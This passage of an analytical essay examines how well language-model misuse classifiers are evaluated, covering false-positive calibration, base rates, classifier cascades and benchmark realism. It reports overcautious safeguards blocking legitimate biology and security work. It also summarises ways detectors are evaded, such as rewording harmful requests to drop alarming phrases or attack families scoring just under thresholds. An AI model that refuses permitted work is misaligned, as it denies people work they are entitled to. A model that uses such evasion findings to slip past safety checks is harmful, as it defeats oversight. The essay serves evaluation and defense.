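| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A paper that used only Dolly as benign test data could honestly report that the probe on Llama-2 catches 95% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. On prompts from real users, an operator would have to accept either a higher false positive rate or a lower detection rate.

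The averages also hide some near-total failures. After the researchers recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat, the detector caught 11.4% of one family of suffix-based attacks on Llama-2 and 0.2% on Llama-3, even though the AUROCs for that family were 0.942 and 0.918. This can happen if the attacks all get nearly the same score, because the AUROC is then the share of benign prompts that score lower. An AUROC of 0.942 would mean that about 5.8% of benign prompts score higher than the attacks, so a threshold that only 5% of benign prompts exceed would lie just above nearly all of the attacks. On Llama-2, the share caught rose from 11.4% to 100% when the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, which closely fits this explanation.

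All the attacks in that family shared one underlying request, so the researchers built a version with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Other families and detectors showed the same weakness. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable family despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more on that family.

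The detectors caught far fewer attacks under a stricter limit on false alarms. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the best average detection rate across the twelve families was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught 17.4%. The perplexity filter caught every attack in the suffix-based family on three of the four models, but never averaged more than about 17% across all the families.

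Giving the detector examples of the prompts it misses had side effects. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious prompts in MTK's bank with prompts resembling the suffix-based family and set the threshold again. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the targeted family fell too, and the average for the others dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%. Randomly redrawing the bank could also move detection of the suffix-based family on Mistral anywhere between 0% and 100%, so a published result from a single draw may depend heavily on luck. Out of about 50 random seeds for each model, the ones in MTK's public release ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth, though the researchers draw no conclusion about why.

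These experiments don't show how well a current commercial safeguard works. The four chat models have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, and some of the detectors are adaptations of the original versions. The large classifiers that Anthropic trains on many synthetic examples could well separate attacks from ordinary prompts better. The attacks were also published prompts that nobody had revised to evade the detectors, and an attacker who did so would probably succeed more often. The finding about calibration depends less on the age of the models, because it concerns the difference between two sets of benign prompts. However, ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate any particular company's users, and software assigned WildChat's benign labels.

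### Developers who own the traffic

A company that runs a chatbot already has its users' conversations, so it doesn't need simulated ones. Sharma and colleagues, whose work Anthropic published in January 2025, drew their 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. Adding the classifiers raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the figure is somewhat imprecise, but Lincoln Laboratory had nothing comparable for its simulated base.

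This figure covers a classifier that looked only for chemical weapons content. When the researchers applied the same improved methods to broader rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. An average over all users is also a poor guide to refusals for people whose work is close to a forbidden subject. On 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% and the chemical weapons classifiers blocked another 3.4%, roughly nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions. A chemist might therefore find the system much more obstructive than the headline figure suggests.

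A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported a flag rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, for Anthropic's newer system in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a developer normally runs a new classifier on live traffic and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. This lets the developer test on real requests without inconveniencing anyone, and on far more of them than a small sample would include. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 would produce only two or three flags. But users never see a refusal, so the developer can't observe how they would rephrase or retry.

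The flag rate includes any real attacks that the classifier caught. If $\pi$ is the share of traffic that consists of attacks, then

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

The first term can't be negative, so the FPR is at most the flag rate divided by $1-\pi$. When attacks are rare, the true FPR was therefore at most about 0.05%. How many of the flags were correct depends heavily on $\pi$.

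The two headline numbers, 0.38% and 0.05%, come from different tests. The older number is an increase in refused conversations on Claude.ai, for chemical weapons alone, while the newer one is the share of queries to a different model refused by a classifier with a wider scope. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers, which refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Compared with that version, the newer classifier reduces refusals modestly, from 0.073% to 0.05%.

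The same paper contains a more useful comparison, between WildChat and production traffic. The researchers had set the thresholds of three earlier systems so that the classifiers would flag 0.1% of WildChat. In production, those systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of traffic, so WildChat slightly overestimated the production rates. Part of the drop is expected in the system with the lowest rate, because a cheaper classifier first decided which exchanges the calibrated one would see. Still, this is close to what McHugh had asked Lincoln Laboratory for, which was results for the same detectors on both substitute and real data. It also fits the finding of Tehabsim and colleagues that thresholds carry over better from one group of real users to another than from curated prompts.

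Anthropic used its production traffic more for testing than for training. Sharma and colleagues got their ordinary benign training examples from outside contractors rather than from production. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers.

### Who still depends on substitutes

McHugh's objection largely fails when a developer measures refusals on its own traffic, at least for the product and period measured. The small-network problem can return if the developer applies the result elsewhere. The 5,000 conversations came from Claude.ai, so they may be a poor guide to businesses that send Claude requests through their own software. Results also go out of date when the classifier changes. The 0.05% figure applies to the safeguards on Sonnet 4.5, while the safeguards Anthropic launched with Fable 5 about five months later blocked almost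 all biology queries at first.

The objection applies almost fully to academic researchers who calibrate and test on curated prompts, and less to those who use logs from real users. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access. These users may well avoid confidential work and embarrassing questions, and chat logs contain little of what AI agents do. Even *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which studies how to detect changes in traffic, had to take its benign streams from a public dataset, WildGuardMix. The paper warns that production traffic may vary more and need larger calibration sets. It also warns that real requests arrive in related bursts, which violates an assumption behind one of its guarantees.

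A company that installs a supplier's classifier is in a better position than an academic, because it has its own traffic. But if it keeps the supplied threshold, it relies on that traffic resembling the supplier's test data. The results on ToxicChat suggest that it could get several times as many false alarms as it expected. It can avoid this fairly easily by first running the classifier in shadow mode and setting the threshold from its own users' scores, but it may then find that the classifier catches fewer attacks than advertised.

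Nobody outside Anthropic can check its figures by drawing another 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, or by looking through the flagged queries to see who was affected. Outsiders can run a public classifier on WildChat, but Anthropic's classifiers aren't public. McHugh could at least download the Lincoln Laboratory recordings and find that the traffic was suspiciously light. The privacy concerns that led Lincoln Laboratory to simulate its traffic now prevent outsiders from checking Anthropic's much better measurement.

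## Thresholds, rare attacks and the cost of false alarms

A detector's TPR, its FPR and the base rate (the share of traffic that is an attack) determine what share of its alarms are correct.

### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, asked how likely it is that an alarm indicates a real intrusion. Let $I$ stand for an intrusion and $A$ for an alarm. Some alarms come from intrusions and the rest from benign activity, and Bayes' theorem gives the share that come from intrusions:

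$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

Here $P(I)$ is the base rate, $P(A \mid I)$ is the TPR and $P(A \mid \neg I)$ is the FPR. Researchers usually call the result precision.

Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in every 100,000 belong to an intrusion. With perfect detection and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, the precision is

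$$\frac{2 \times 10^{-5} \times 1}{2 \times 10^{-5} \times 1 + 0.99998 \times 10^{-5}} \approx 0.67$$

Even with this extremely good detector, one alarm in three is false. If it catches 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, precision falls to 58%. For a given base rate, precision depends on the ratio of TPR to FPR. The TPRs of usable detectors rarely differ by more than a factor of about two, while their FPRs can differ by a factor of a thousand. The FPR therefore mostly determines how far an analyst can trust an alarm.

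A limit on the number of false alarms doesn't solve the problem. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so an FPR of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day. One person might be able to check that many, but with only two intrusions to find, about 2% of the alarms would be real. Axelsson expected people to stop paying attention well before so many of the alarms were false. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

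Axelsson compared published results with his target of a 70% true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The anomaly detectors in his main comparison had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best system in Lincoln Laboratory's 1998 evaluation came close to the target, but he questioned how well that result would carry over to real networks.

An operator learns very little from the absence of an alarm when attacks are this rare. In Axelsson's example, a detector that never fired would be right about 99.998% of the records it passed. For the same reason, a developer who reports that nearly all unflagged conversations are harmless has said almost nothing about how many attacks the classifier misses.

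### The same calculation for a chat service

Suppose, for illustration, that a chat service handles 10 million exchanges a day, that 100 of them are real attempts to get dangerous help, and that its classifier catches 90% of those attempts. The table shows the results at two false-positive rates, alongside the same classifier's precision on a test set in which half the items are attacks.

| FPR | False flags a day | Real attempts flagged | Precision in service | Precision on the test set |
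|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | About 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% | 99.9% |
| 1% | About 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% | 98.9% |

The two settings differ by one percentage point on the test set, but the worse one produces twenty times as many false flags in service. The TPR and FPR don't depend on how many attacks the test set contains, so researchers can measure both on a balanced set. But precision, accuracy and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) depend on the proportion of attacks, so a high value on a balanced set is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform in a service where attacks are rare.

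Many test sets are also too small to measure the FPRs that matter. Even if a classifier flagged nothing, a researcher would need about 6,000 benign prompts to be 95% confident that its FPR was below 0.05%. For half of the flags in the example to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.0009%, and confirming that would take over 300,000 benign prompts.

The figure of 100 real attempts is invented, and good evidence about the true base rate is scarce. McPhillips (2026) reported in the CNN story *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic had found about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity in 30 days. This suggests that such cases are very rare among Claude's users. But one effort could involve hundreds of exchanges, Anthropic could count only the efforts it noticed, and it did not know whether any of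 these people intended harm.

Attempts to get insults or sexual content are presumably much more common. If one exchange in 100 broke the rules, about 48% of the flags raised by the classifier with an FPR of 1% would be correct. Axelsson's result therefore applies most severely to the rare, dangerous misuse that most worries developers.

Axelsson also pointed out that someone has to decide how much data counts as one event. This matters when comparing developers' figures. The 0.05% flag rate for Anthropic's safeguards on Sonnet 4.5 is a share of queries, whereas Anthropic reported at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If each query independently had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, a session of 100 queries would have about a 5% chance of at least one flag. The two figures could describe equally sensitive classifiers or very different ones, depending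 on session length and how strongly the flags clustered.

### When people review the alarms

Axelsson's limit applies directly wherever a person has to investigate each alarm. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per flag, the 5,090 flags in the better row of the table would take about 850 hours a day, or more than 100 people working full time. The flags in the worse row would require more than 2,000 people to find the same 90 attempts.

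Developers who block automatically still have to do some of this work. Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. Its staff or software must then pick out the few attackers from a much larger group of flagged users.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is too costly when hackers are a tiny share of users, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond, which can help because more evidence accumulates during the wait.

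Suppose the chat service's exchanges come from 500,000 people who each have 20 a day, and that five attackers make all 100 real attempts. At an FPR of 0.05%, only about 24 innocent users would get two or more false flags in a day if the flags were independent. Nearly all the attackers would get at least two. A reviewer who looked only at users with repeated flags would have about 29 accounts to check instead of thousands of exchanges, and about one in six of those accounts would belong to an attacker.

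The calculation is too optimistic because false alarms are not independent. A virologist who asks about viruses all day could easily collect more flags than a cautious attacker. The general approach still seems sound, and it requires the developer to keep records. With the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives.

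### When the classifier blocks automatically

When a classifier blocks exchanges without human review, the 5,000 false flags in the example amount to one wrongful refusal in 2,000 exchanges, which most users would hardly notice. A precision of 1.8% would make a human review queue unworkable, but it is acceptable for automatic blocking as long as the total refusal rate stays low.

Precision still affects whether the blocks are worth their cost. In the example, the classifier refuses about 56 legitimate requests for each real attempt it stops at an FPR of 0.05%, and about 1,100 at 1%. Let $c_F$ be the cost of wrongly blocking an exchange and $c_M$ the cost of letting a real attempt through. If an exchange has probability $p$ of being an attack, blocking it does more good than harm when

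$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c_F}{c_M}$$

In ordinary moderation, a miss might let through an insulting poem. If that is about as bad as refusing three legitimate requests, the classifier should block only when $p$ is above 25%. A developer might judge that missing a request for help with a biological weapon is a million times worse than refusing a legitimate request. The classifier should then block any exchange with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being an attack. The average exchange in the example has a one-in-100,000 chance, so this rule would block almost everything.

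That result shows how strongly the decision depends on a cost that nobody can measure well. A single miss also rarely gives an attacker everything they need for a weapon, so $c_M$ for one exchange may be far below the cost of a completed attack. But the rule helps explain why a developer might block a whole subject. Anthropic blocked biology when it launched Fable 5 because it judged that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It compared the broad block with holding back the model for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards, rather than with a precise classifier it could have used immediately.

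The rule also suggests that a more capable model needs a lower threshold, because a miss can do more harm. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, the company chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyber tasks. Even so, Fable 5.1's updated safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

The table keeps the TPR at 90% in both rows, but lowering a real classifier's threshold would normally catch more attacks. If raising the FPR from 0.05% to 1% also raised the TPR to 99%, the service would catch nine more attempts a day and make 95,000 more refusals, which is over 10,000 refusals per additional attempt. A developer choosing a threshold needs this marginal figure, which is about ten times the average of roughly 1,000 refusals per attempt at the lower threshold.

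### Two classifiers in sequence

A developer can screen accurately with less computing by running a small classifier before a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues described such a cascade in January 2026. The small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of traffic to a classifier roughly three times as large, and only the larger one can trigger a refusal. A false alarm from the small classifier therefore uses some computing time but doesn't affect the user.

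The rates of the two stages multiply:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \mathrm{TPR}_1 \times \mathrm{TPR}_2, \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{FPR}_1 \times \mathrm{FPR}_2$$

$\mathrm{TPR}_2$ and $\mathrm{FPR}_2$ describe the large classifier only on the exchanges it receives. In the illustrative service, it would receive about a million exchanges a day. If these included 99 of the 100 real attempts, the share of attacks would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The overall FPR would stay within 0.05% if the large classifier flagged no more than 0.5% of the benign exchanges it received. Meeting that limit may still be difficult, because those benign exchanges are the ones that look most like attacks.

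A cascade with the same overall TPR and FPR as a single classifier has the same precision, so Axelsson's result still applies. If people had to review the final flags and wanted half of them to be correct, the large classifier could flag only about 90 of its million benign exchanges.

The main gain is a reduction in compute. If the large classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange it checks, the small one uses about a third of a unit on every exchange, and the large one adds a tenth of a unit on average. The small classifier therefore accounts for 77% of the total of about 0.43 units, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. A developer can use the saved compute to run a more accurate second stage, whose lower FPR would improve precision.

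The small classifier can raise many false alarms, but it must miss few attacks, because the large one checks only the exchanges that the small one flags. If the small classifier catches 80% of attacks, the whole system can't catch more than 80%. If the large classifier recognises 95% of the attacks it receives, the small one has to flag almost 95% of all attacks for the system to catch 90%.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming. This reverses the usual method, which sets the threshold from benign data and a tolerable FPR. It also makes the system depend on those attacks being representative, since an unfamiliar attack that scores below the small classifier's threshold will get through however good the large classifier is.

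In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested on production traffic, the first stage is a probe that needs almost no extra computation, because it reuses numbers the guarded model has already computed. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a larger classifier. With a final flag rate of 0.05%, the system would refuse roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. It decides whether to refuse using a weighted combination of the two stages' scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the larger classifier agreed less often in how they ranked jailbreak attempts than a pair of ordinary classifiers did, so each supplied some information the other lacked.

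According to the same paper, OpenAI has used a cascade whose first stage checks whether the content concerns biology. A broad topic filter has an easier task than a jailbreak detector and may miss fewer harmful requests, but it sends all biology questions, including students', to the second stage. An attacker can still get past it by hiding the subject.

### What false blocks cost legitimate users

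Fable 5's false blocks were mainly in a few subjects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

A small test published on seconds0.pages.dev shows the same concentration. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, but all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology. With so few questions, the difference between the two biology subjects could be chance, but blocking clearly depended much more on a question's subject than on its danger.

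The August update made everyday health and educational questions much less likely to trigger a fallback. But Anthropic said that questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still trigger one, and that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Better training may not fully solve this problem. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom. A drug developer and a poisoner could ask the same question about such a toxin, and a classifier that sees only the text would have to give both the same score.

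Constantinides and Quick (2026) describe the effect on their work in *Asking open models about molecular biology*. They asked several models how saponin, a soap-like substance, helps break open human cells in clinical samples so that researchers can remove the human DNA before looking for microbes. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quick, a molecular biologist, graded the open-weight answers between 60% and 85% and the Opus 5 answer at 75%. This was a single question, but they also describe erratic behaviour over a longer period. In one week, Opus refused a basic question about DNA structure but freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses.

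techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry account by a product engineer, makes a similar complaint. The engineer asked Claude Code to look for security flaws in their own product. It found one with a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. This false block delayed the repair until the engineer switched to an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the result.

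These accounts come from people with a reason to complain, so they can't show how common the problem is. They do complicate the weighing of false alarms against missed attacks, because an attacker can switch to an open-weight model as easily as a biologist or an engineer can. A block prevents only the harm that the guarded model would have made possible beyond what unguarded models already allow. That may be a lot for Fable 5, which Anthropic says can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, but blocking the question about saponin apparently prevented no harm.

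### Access programmes

Developers have tried to reduce the harm from false alarms by relaxing safeguards for users whose work they have checked. In Axelsson's formula, checking lowers $P(I)$ for approved users, so developers can justify a higher threshold for them. Checking also gives developers information that isn't in a request's text, which may help with dual-use questions that a classifier can't resolve.

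Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Organisations can also apply to do authorised penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and a few can get access for testing critical infrastructure such as power grids. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as Liu notes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

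An individual who applies must provide a government photo ID, and participants generally have to let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for penetration testing, though high demand has slowed the penetration-testing reviews. The engineer who switched to GLM objected to the wait, the ID check and the data retention. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes another user who got approval for dual-use work a few days after applying. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work after approval.

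Biologists waited longer for comparable access. When Anthropic published *Expanding support for scientists* in August, it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, though it had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme. By the release of *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life sciences researchers could apply to use that model's advanced capabilities.

Checking credentials may lower the base rate less in biology than one would expect. McPhillips describes biological case studies involving people whom Anthropic called "working scientists". Some might have passed such a check, and Anthropic could not say whether their research was legitimate.

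## Whether the test attacks resemble real ones

A detector's TPR depends on which attacks the researchers put in the test set, just as its FPR depends on the benign items. Test attacks can be stale, meaning that attackers once used them but developers have since learned to catch them. They can also be artificial, either in form (no real attacker would word or time an attack that way) or in proportion (the set has far too many of one kind). Using newer attacks fixes staleness, but the test set can still be artificial.

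### Scripted exploits and scheduled tools

For Lincoln Laboratory's 1998 evaluation, Lippmann and colleagues spent between a week and a month on each attack, getting it to work on the test network, automating it and sometimes making a stealthier version. Some scenarios followed transcripts of real intrusions into Air Force computers, and others came from publicly known attacks. The researchers also looked for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. The best detectors missed roughly half of the new attacks that broke in from outside or disabled a service, which suggests the test was not outdated or especially easy at the time.

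The proportions were less realistic. Of just over 300 attacks, 114 were attempts by someone with an ordinary account to take full control of a machine, 99 disabled a service, 64 were scans and 34 were break-ins from outside. On real networks, scans were by far the most commonly reported of these. An overall detection rate is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{TPR}_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of test attacks of kind $k$. If the shares are wrong, the average can mislead even when every $\mathrm{TPR}_k$ is accurate.

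The KDD Cup 99 dataset made this problem much worse. Its creators turned the 1998 recordings into a table of individual connections, so a flooding attack that opened thousands of connections counted thousands of times. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) removed the repeated records from the test set, which cut the attack records from 250,436 to 29,378 but the benign records only from 60,591 to 47,911. Two flooding attacks, smurf and neptune, made up over 71% of the original test set, or about 88% of its attack records. A detector that caught only those two would therefore have had a TPR of about 88%, although simpler tools can easily spot a flood from its volume.

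Most of the records were also easy to classify. Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven standard kinds of classifier three times each, and all 21 labelled about 87% of the test records correctly. One kind, the support vector machine, scored only 65% on the test set, largely because it mislabelled one very frequent record. The researchers then built a replacement, NSL-KDD, without the repeats and with a larger share of the records that some classifiers had mislabelled. NSL-KDD was a harder test, but its mix of records depended on which ones those 21 classifiers got wrong, and its attacks still dated from 1998.

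In *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization*, Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2018) reviewed eleven earlier datasets and criticised one because its attack mix ignored real-world statistics. They tried to improve on these with their own dataset, CICIDS2017. They chose common attack families from a 2016 industry report, so the attacks were reasonably current. They mostly used publicly available tools, and some of the targets were deliberately vulnerable, including a web application made for practising attacks and a server on which they had installed encryption software with the Heartbleed flaw.

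The attacks also followed a timetable, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page gives to the minute. Monday had only benign traffic. On Tuesday one tool guessed file-transfer passwords from 9:20 to 10:20 and remote-login passwords from 14:00 to 15:00. On Wednesday four tools for overloading a web server ran in turn between 9:47 and 11:23. On Thursday an attack on a database lasted two minutes. Each attack's share of the dataset therefore depends on how long the tool ran and how many connections it opened. A real intruder might wait days between steps or rely mostly on stolen passwords and ordinary administrative software. The attacks in CICIDS2017 are much less dated than those of 1998 but about as artificial, and the dataset also has faults in its labels and features.

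### Where the harmful requests came from

Much jailbreak research still relies on four older datasets. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) traces AdvBench to Zou and colleagues, who introduced 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions, later expanded to 574 and 520. They wanted to find a single piece of text that would trigger many harmful behaviours, so they needed many requests that models would normally refuse, and it mattered much less whether anyone would really send them.

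HarmBench followed in 2024 as a standard way to compare automated attacks. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports that it contains 510 harmful behaviours, with results for 18 attack methods on 33 models. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful and 100 benign behaviours, which its creators chose with OpenAI's usage policies in mind. WildJailbreak is mainly a resource for safety training, with harmful and benign prompts in both plain and adversarial forms. All four remain in use, since *Not All Turns Matter* (May 2026) drew on them all.

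These four sets are not fully independent. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) count JailbreakBench and several other benchmarks as derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench. A classifier that does well on all three may therefore have passed something closer to one test than three.

AdvBench also contains many near-duplicate requests. *LJ-Bench* (2026) notes that AdvBench has over 20 questions about bombs, some of them nearly identical. Golchin and Wetter compared every pair of requests and found that over 45% of AdvBench had a near-identical partner, and over 11% had an almost exact copy. At a looser threshold, only about 11% of its requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, at 16%, compared with 3.5% for mathematics problems. Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which sells data,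 so they have some interest in finding fault with free datasets, but anyone can download AdvBench and check.

Repeats make a result look more precise than it is. If $n$ requests come in groups of $m$, and outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, the set has roughly the statistical value of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent requests. With 520 requests in groups of five and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 124.

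The wording is a bigger problem. Requests in AdvBench and HarmBench tend to make their purpose obvious, with phrases such as "without getting caught", and *Behind the Mask* (2025) also describes the requests in AdvBench and JailbreakBench as mostly direct. Golchin and Wetter reworded the requests to remove such language while trying to preserve the intent. Across ten models, the average share of requests that got a harmful and practical answer rose from 3.9% to 87.5% for AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% for HarmBench. A language model judged the answers, and the test measured the models' own refusals rather than a separate classifier. But the increase is large enough to suggest that a low rate of harmful answers to the original requests mostly reflects how well a model recognises alarming words.

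### How a public test set ages

KDD Cup 99 became outdated because attackers and networks changed. Jailbreak sets become outdated in the same way, and also because developers can train on them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that public prompts can raise scores without making a system more robust. WildJailbreak is the clearest case, since a high detection rate on it may mean only that the classifier was trained on its prompts or similar ones. Training on AdvBench could also explain its 3.9% figure, but so could models simply refusing anything overtly criminal.

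Maple and colleagues therefore keep their attacks secret. They took 24 harmful requests in each of eleven categories and applied twelve jailbreak techniques from published research, practitioners and community submissions. They reported results for eleven of the techniques. On eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% for the plain requests to 18.7% under attack. Secrecy stops a developer from memorising these prompts, but it does much less to prevent training on the same published techniques. The test will therefore probably still become less informative over time, only more slowly.

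Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including errors by the automated judge and models that failed to understand the altered prompt. They also suggest that a model may recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. If so, a harmful request is easier to catch in a familiar jailbreak than in plain words.

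### What BELLS measured

Mariaccia and colleagues designed their benchmark, BELLS, to test whether a detector responds to a prompt's content or its form. It sorts prompts by how harmful they are (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether they are direct or written as jailbreaks. A detector that responds to content should flag a harmful question either way, while one that responds to form will miss the direct version and may flag a harmless question that looks like a jailbreak.

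The researchers collected 990 direct prompts, 330 at each level of harm, from public datasets and their own writing. The 330 harmful prompts cover eleven categories equally. GPT-4 labelled all the prompts, then people reviewed the borderline and harmful ones. The researchers then made over 5,000 jailbreak versions by changing the text (for example with a simple encoding), using published story or role-play templates, or having a language model refine the prompt. Of the jailbreaks with harmful content, 85% used templates, so the researchers reweighted the three methods when they calculated detection rates.

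They tested five specialised products, which they call supervisors, and six general language models. The general models got a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. The table shows all five products and the general models with the best and worst overall scores.

| System | Type | Harmful jailbreaks caught | Direct harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
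| GPT-4 | General | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Mistral Large | General | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| LangKit | Specialised | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

LLM Guard caught about 80% of the jailbreaks but almost none of the same kinds of question when they were asked directly. It also failed on simple encodings, which suggests that it had learned what published jailbreaks look like. One would expect this from a detector developed on outdated attacks, and a test using only familiar jailbreaks would not have revealed the problem.

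The "bitter lesson" of the title is an idea from AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. The data support it, though less clearly than the paper suggests. Half of the BELLS score depends on avoiding false alarms, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.5. Mistral Large scored 0.825 and NeMo 0.820, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. NeMo is itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. GPT-4 may have benefited from having labelled the data. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard focus on jailbreaks rather than harmful content in general, so their scores on direct questions partly reflect a task they weren't built for. But Llama Guard 4, which Meta did build for moderating content, caught 70% of direct questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while all six general models caught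 100%.

The experiments date from January and February 2025, and newer products may do much better. Mariaccia and colleagues also couldn't test the classifiers that large developers use internally. Anthropic's classifiers are fine-tuned language models, which is close to the approach the researchers recommend. The specialised products' poor results are therefore only weak evidence against Anthropic's classifiers.

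### What documented misuse looks like

Real misuse often looks very different from an AdvBench request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors and financially motivated criminals, and their projects ranged from a network of fake dating apps to systems for monitoring dissidents. According to the trade publication CyberScoop, one case was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. In its account of the cyber cases, Anthropic argues that the main danger of AI is that it speeds up and widens whole operations, rather than that it produces exploits.

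*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises an earlier study by Anthropic of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware, which a prompt benchmark can at least represent. But together the accounts used AI at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance onward, and many of those stages involve work that a network administrator might also do.

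A biological case looked even less like a benchmark prompt. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. Biologists routinely write grant applications, so a classifier could only have recognised the danger from the science.

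Single-prompt tests leave out the sequence of requests, the tools an agent uses and the history of the account. It isn't obvious whether this makes them too optimistic or too pessimistic. Suppose an operation takes 50 requests, each with an independent probability $q$ of being flagged. The chance of at least one flag is

$$1-(1-q)^{50}$$

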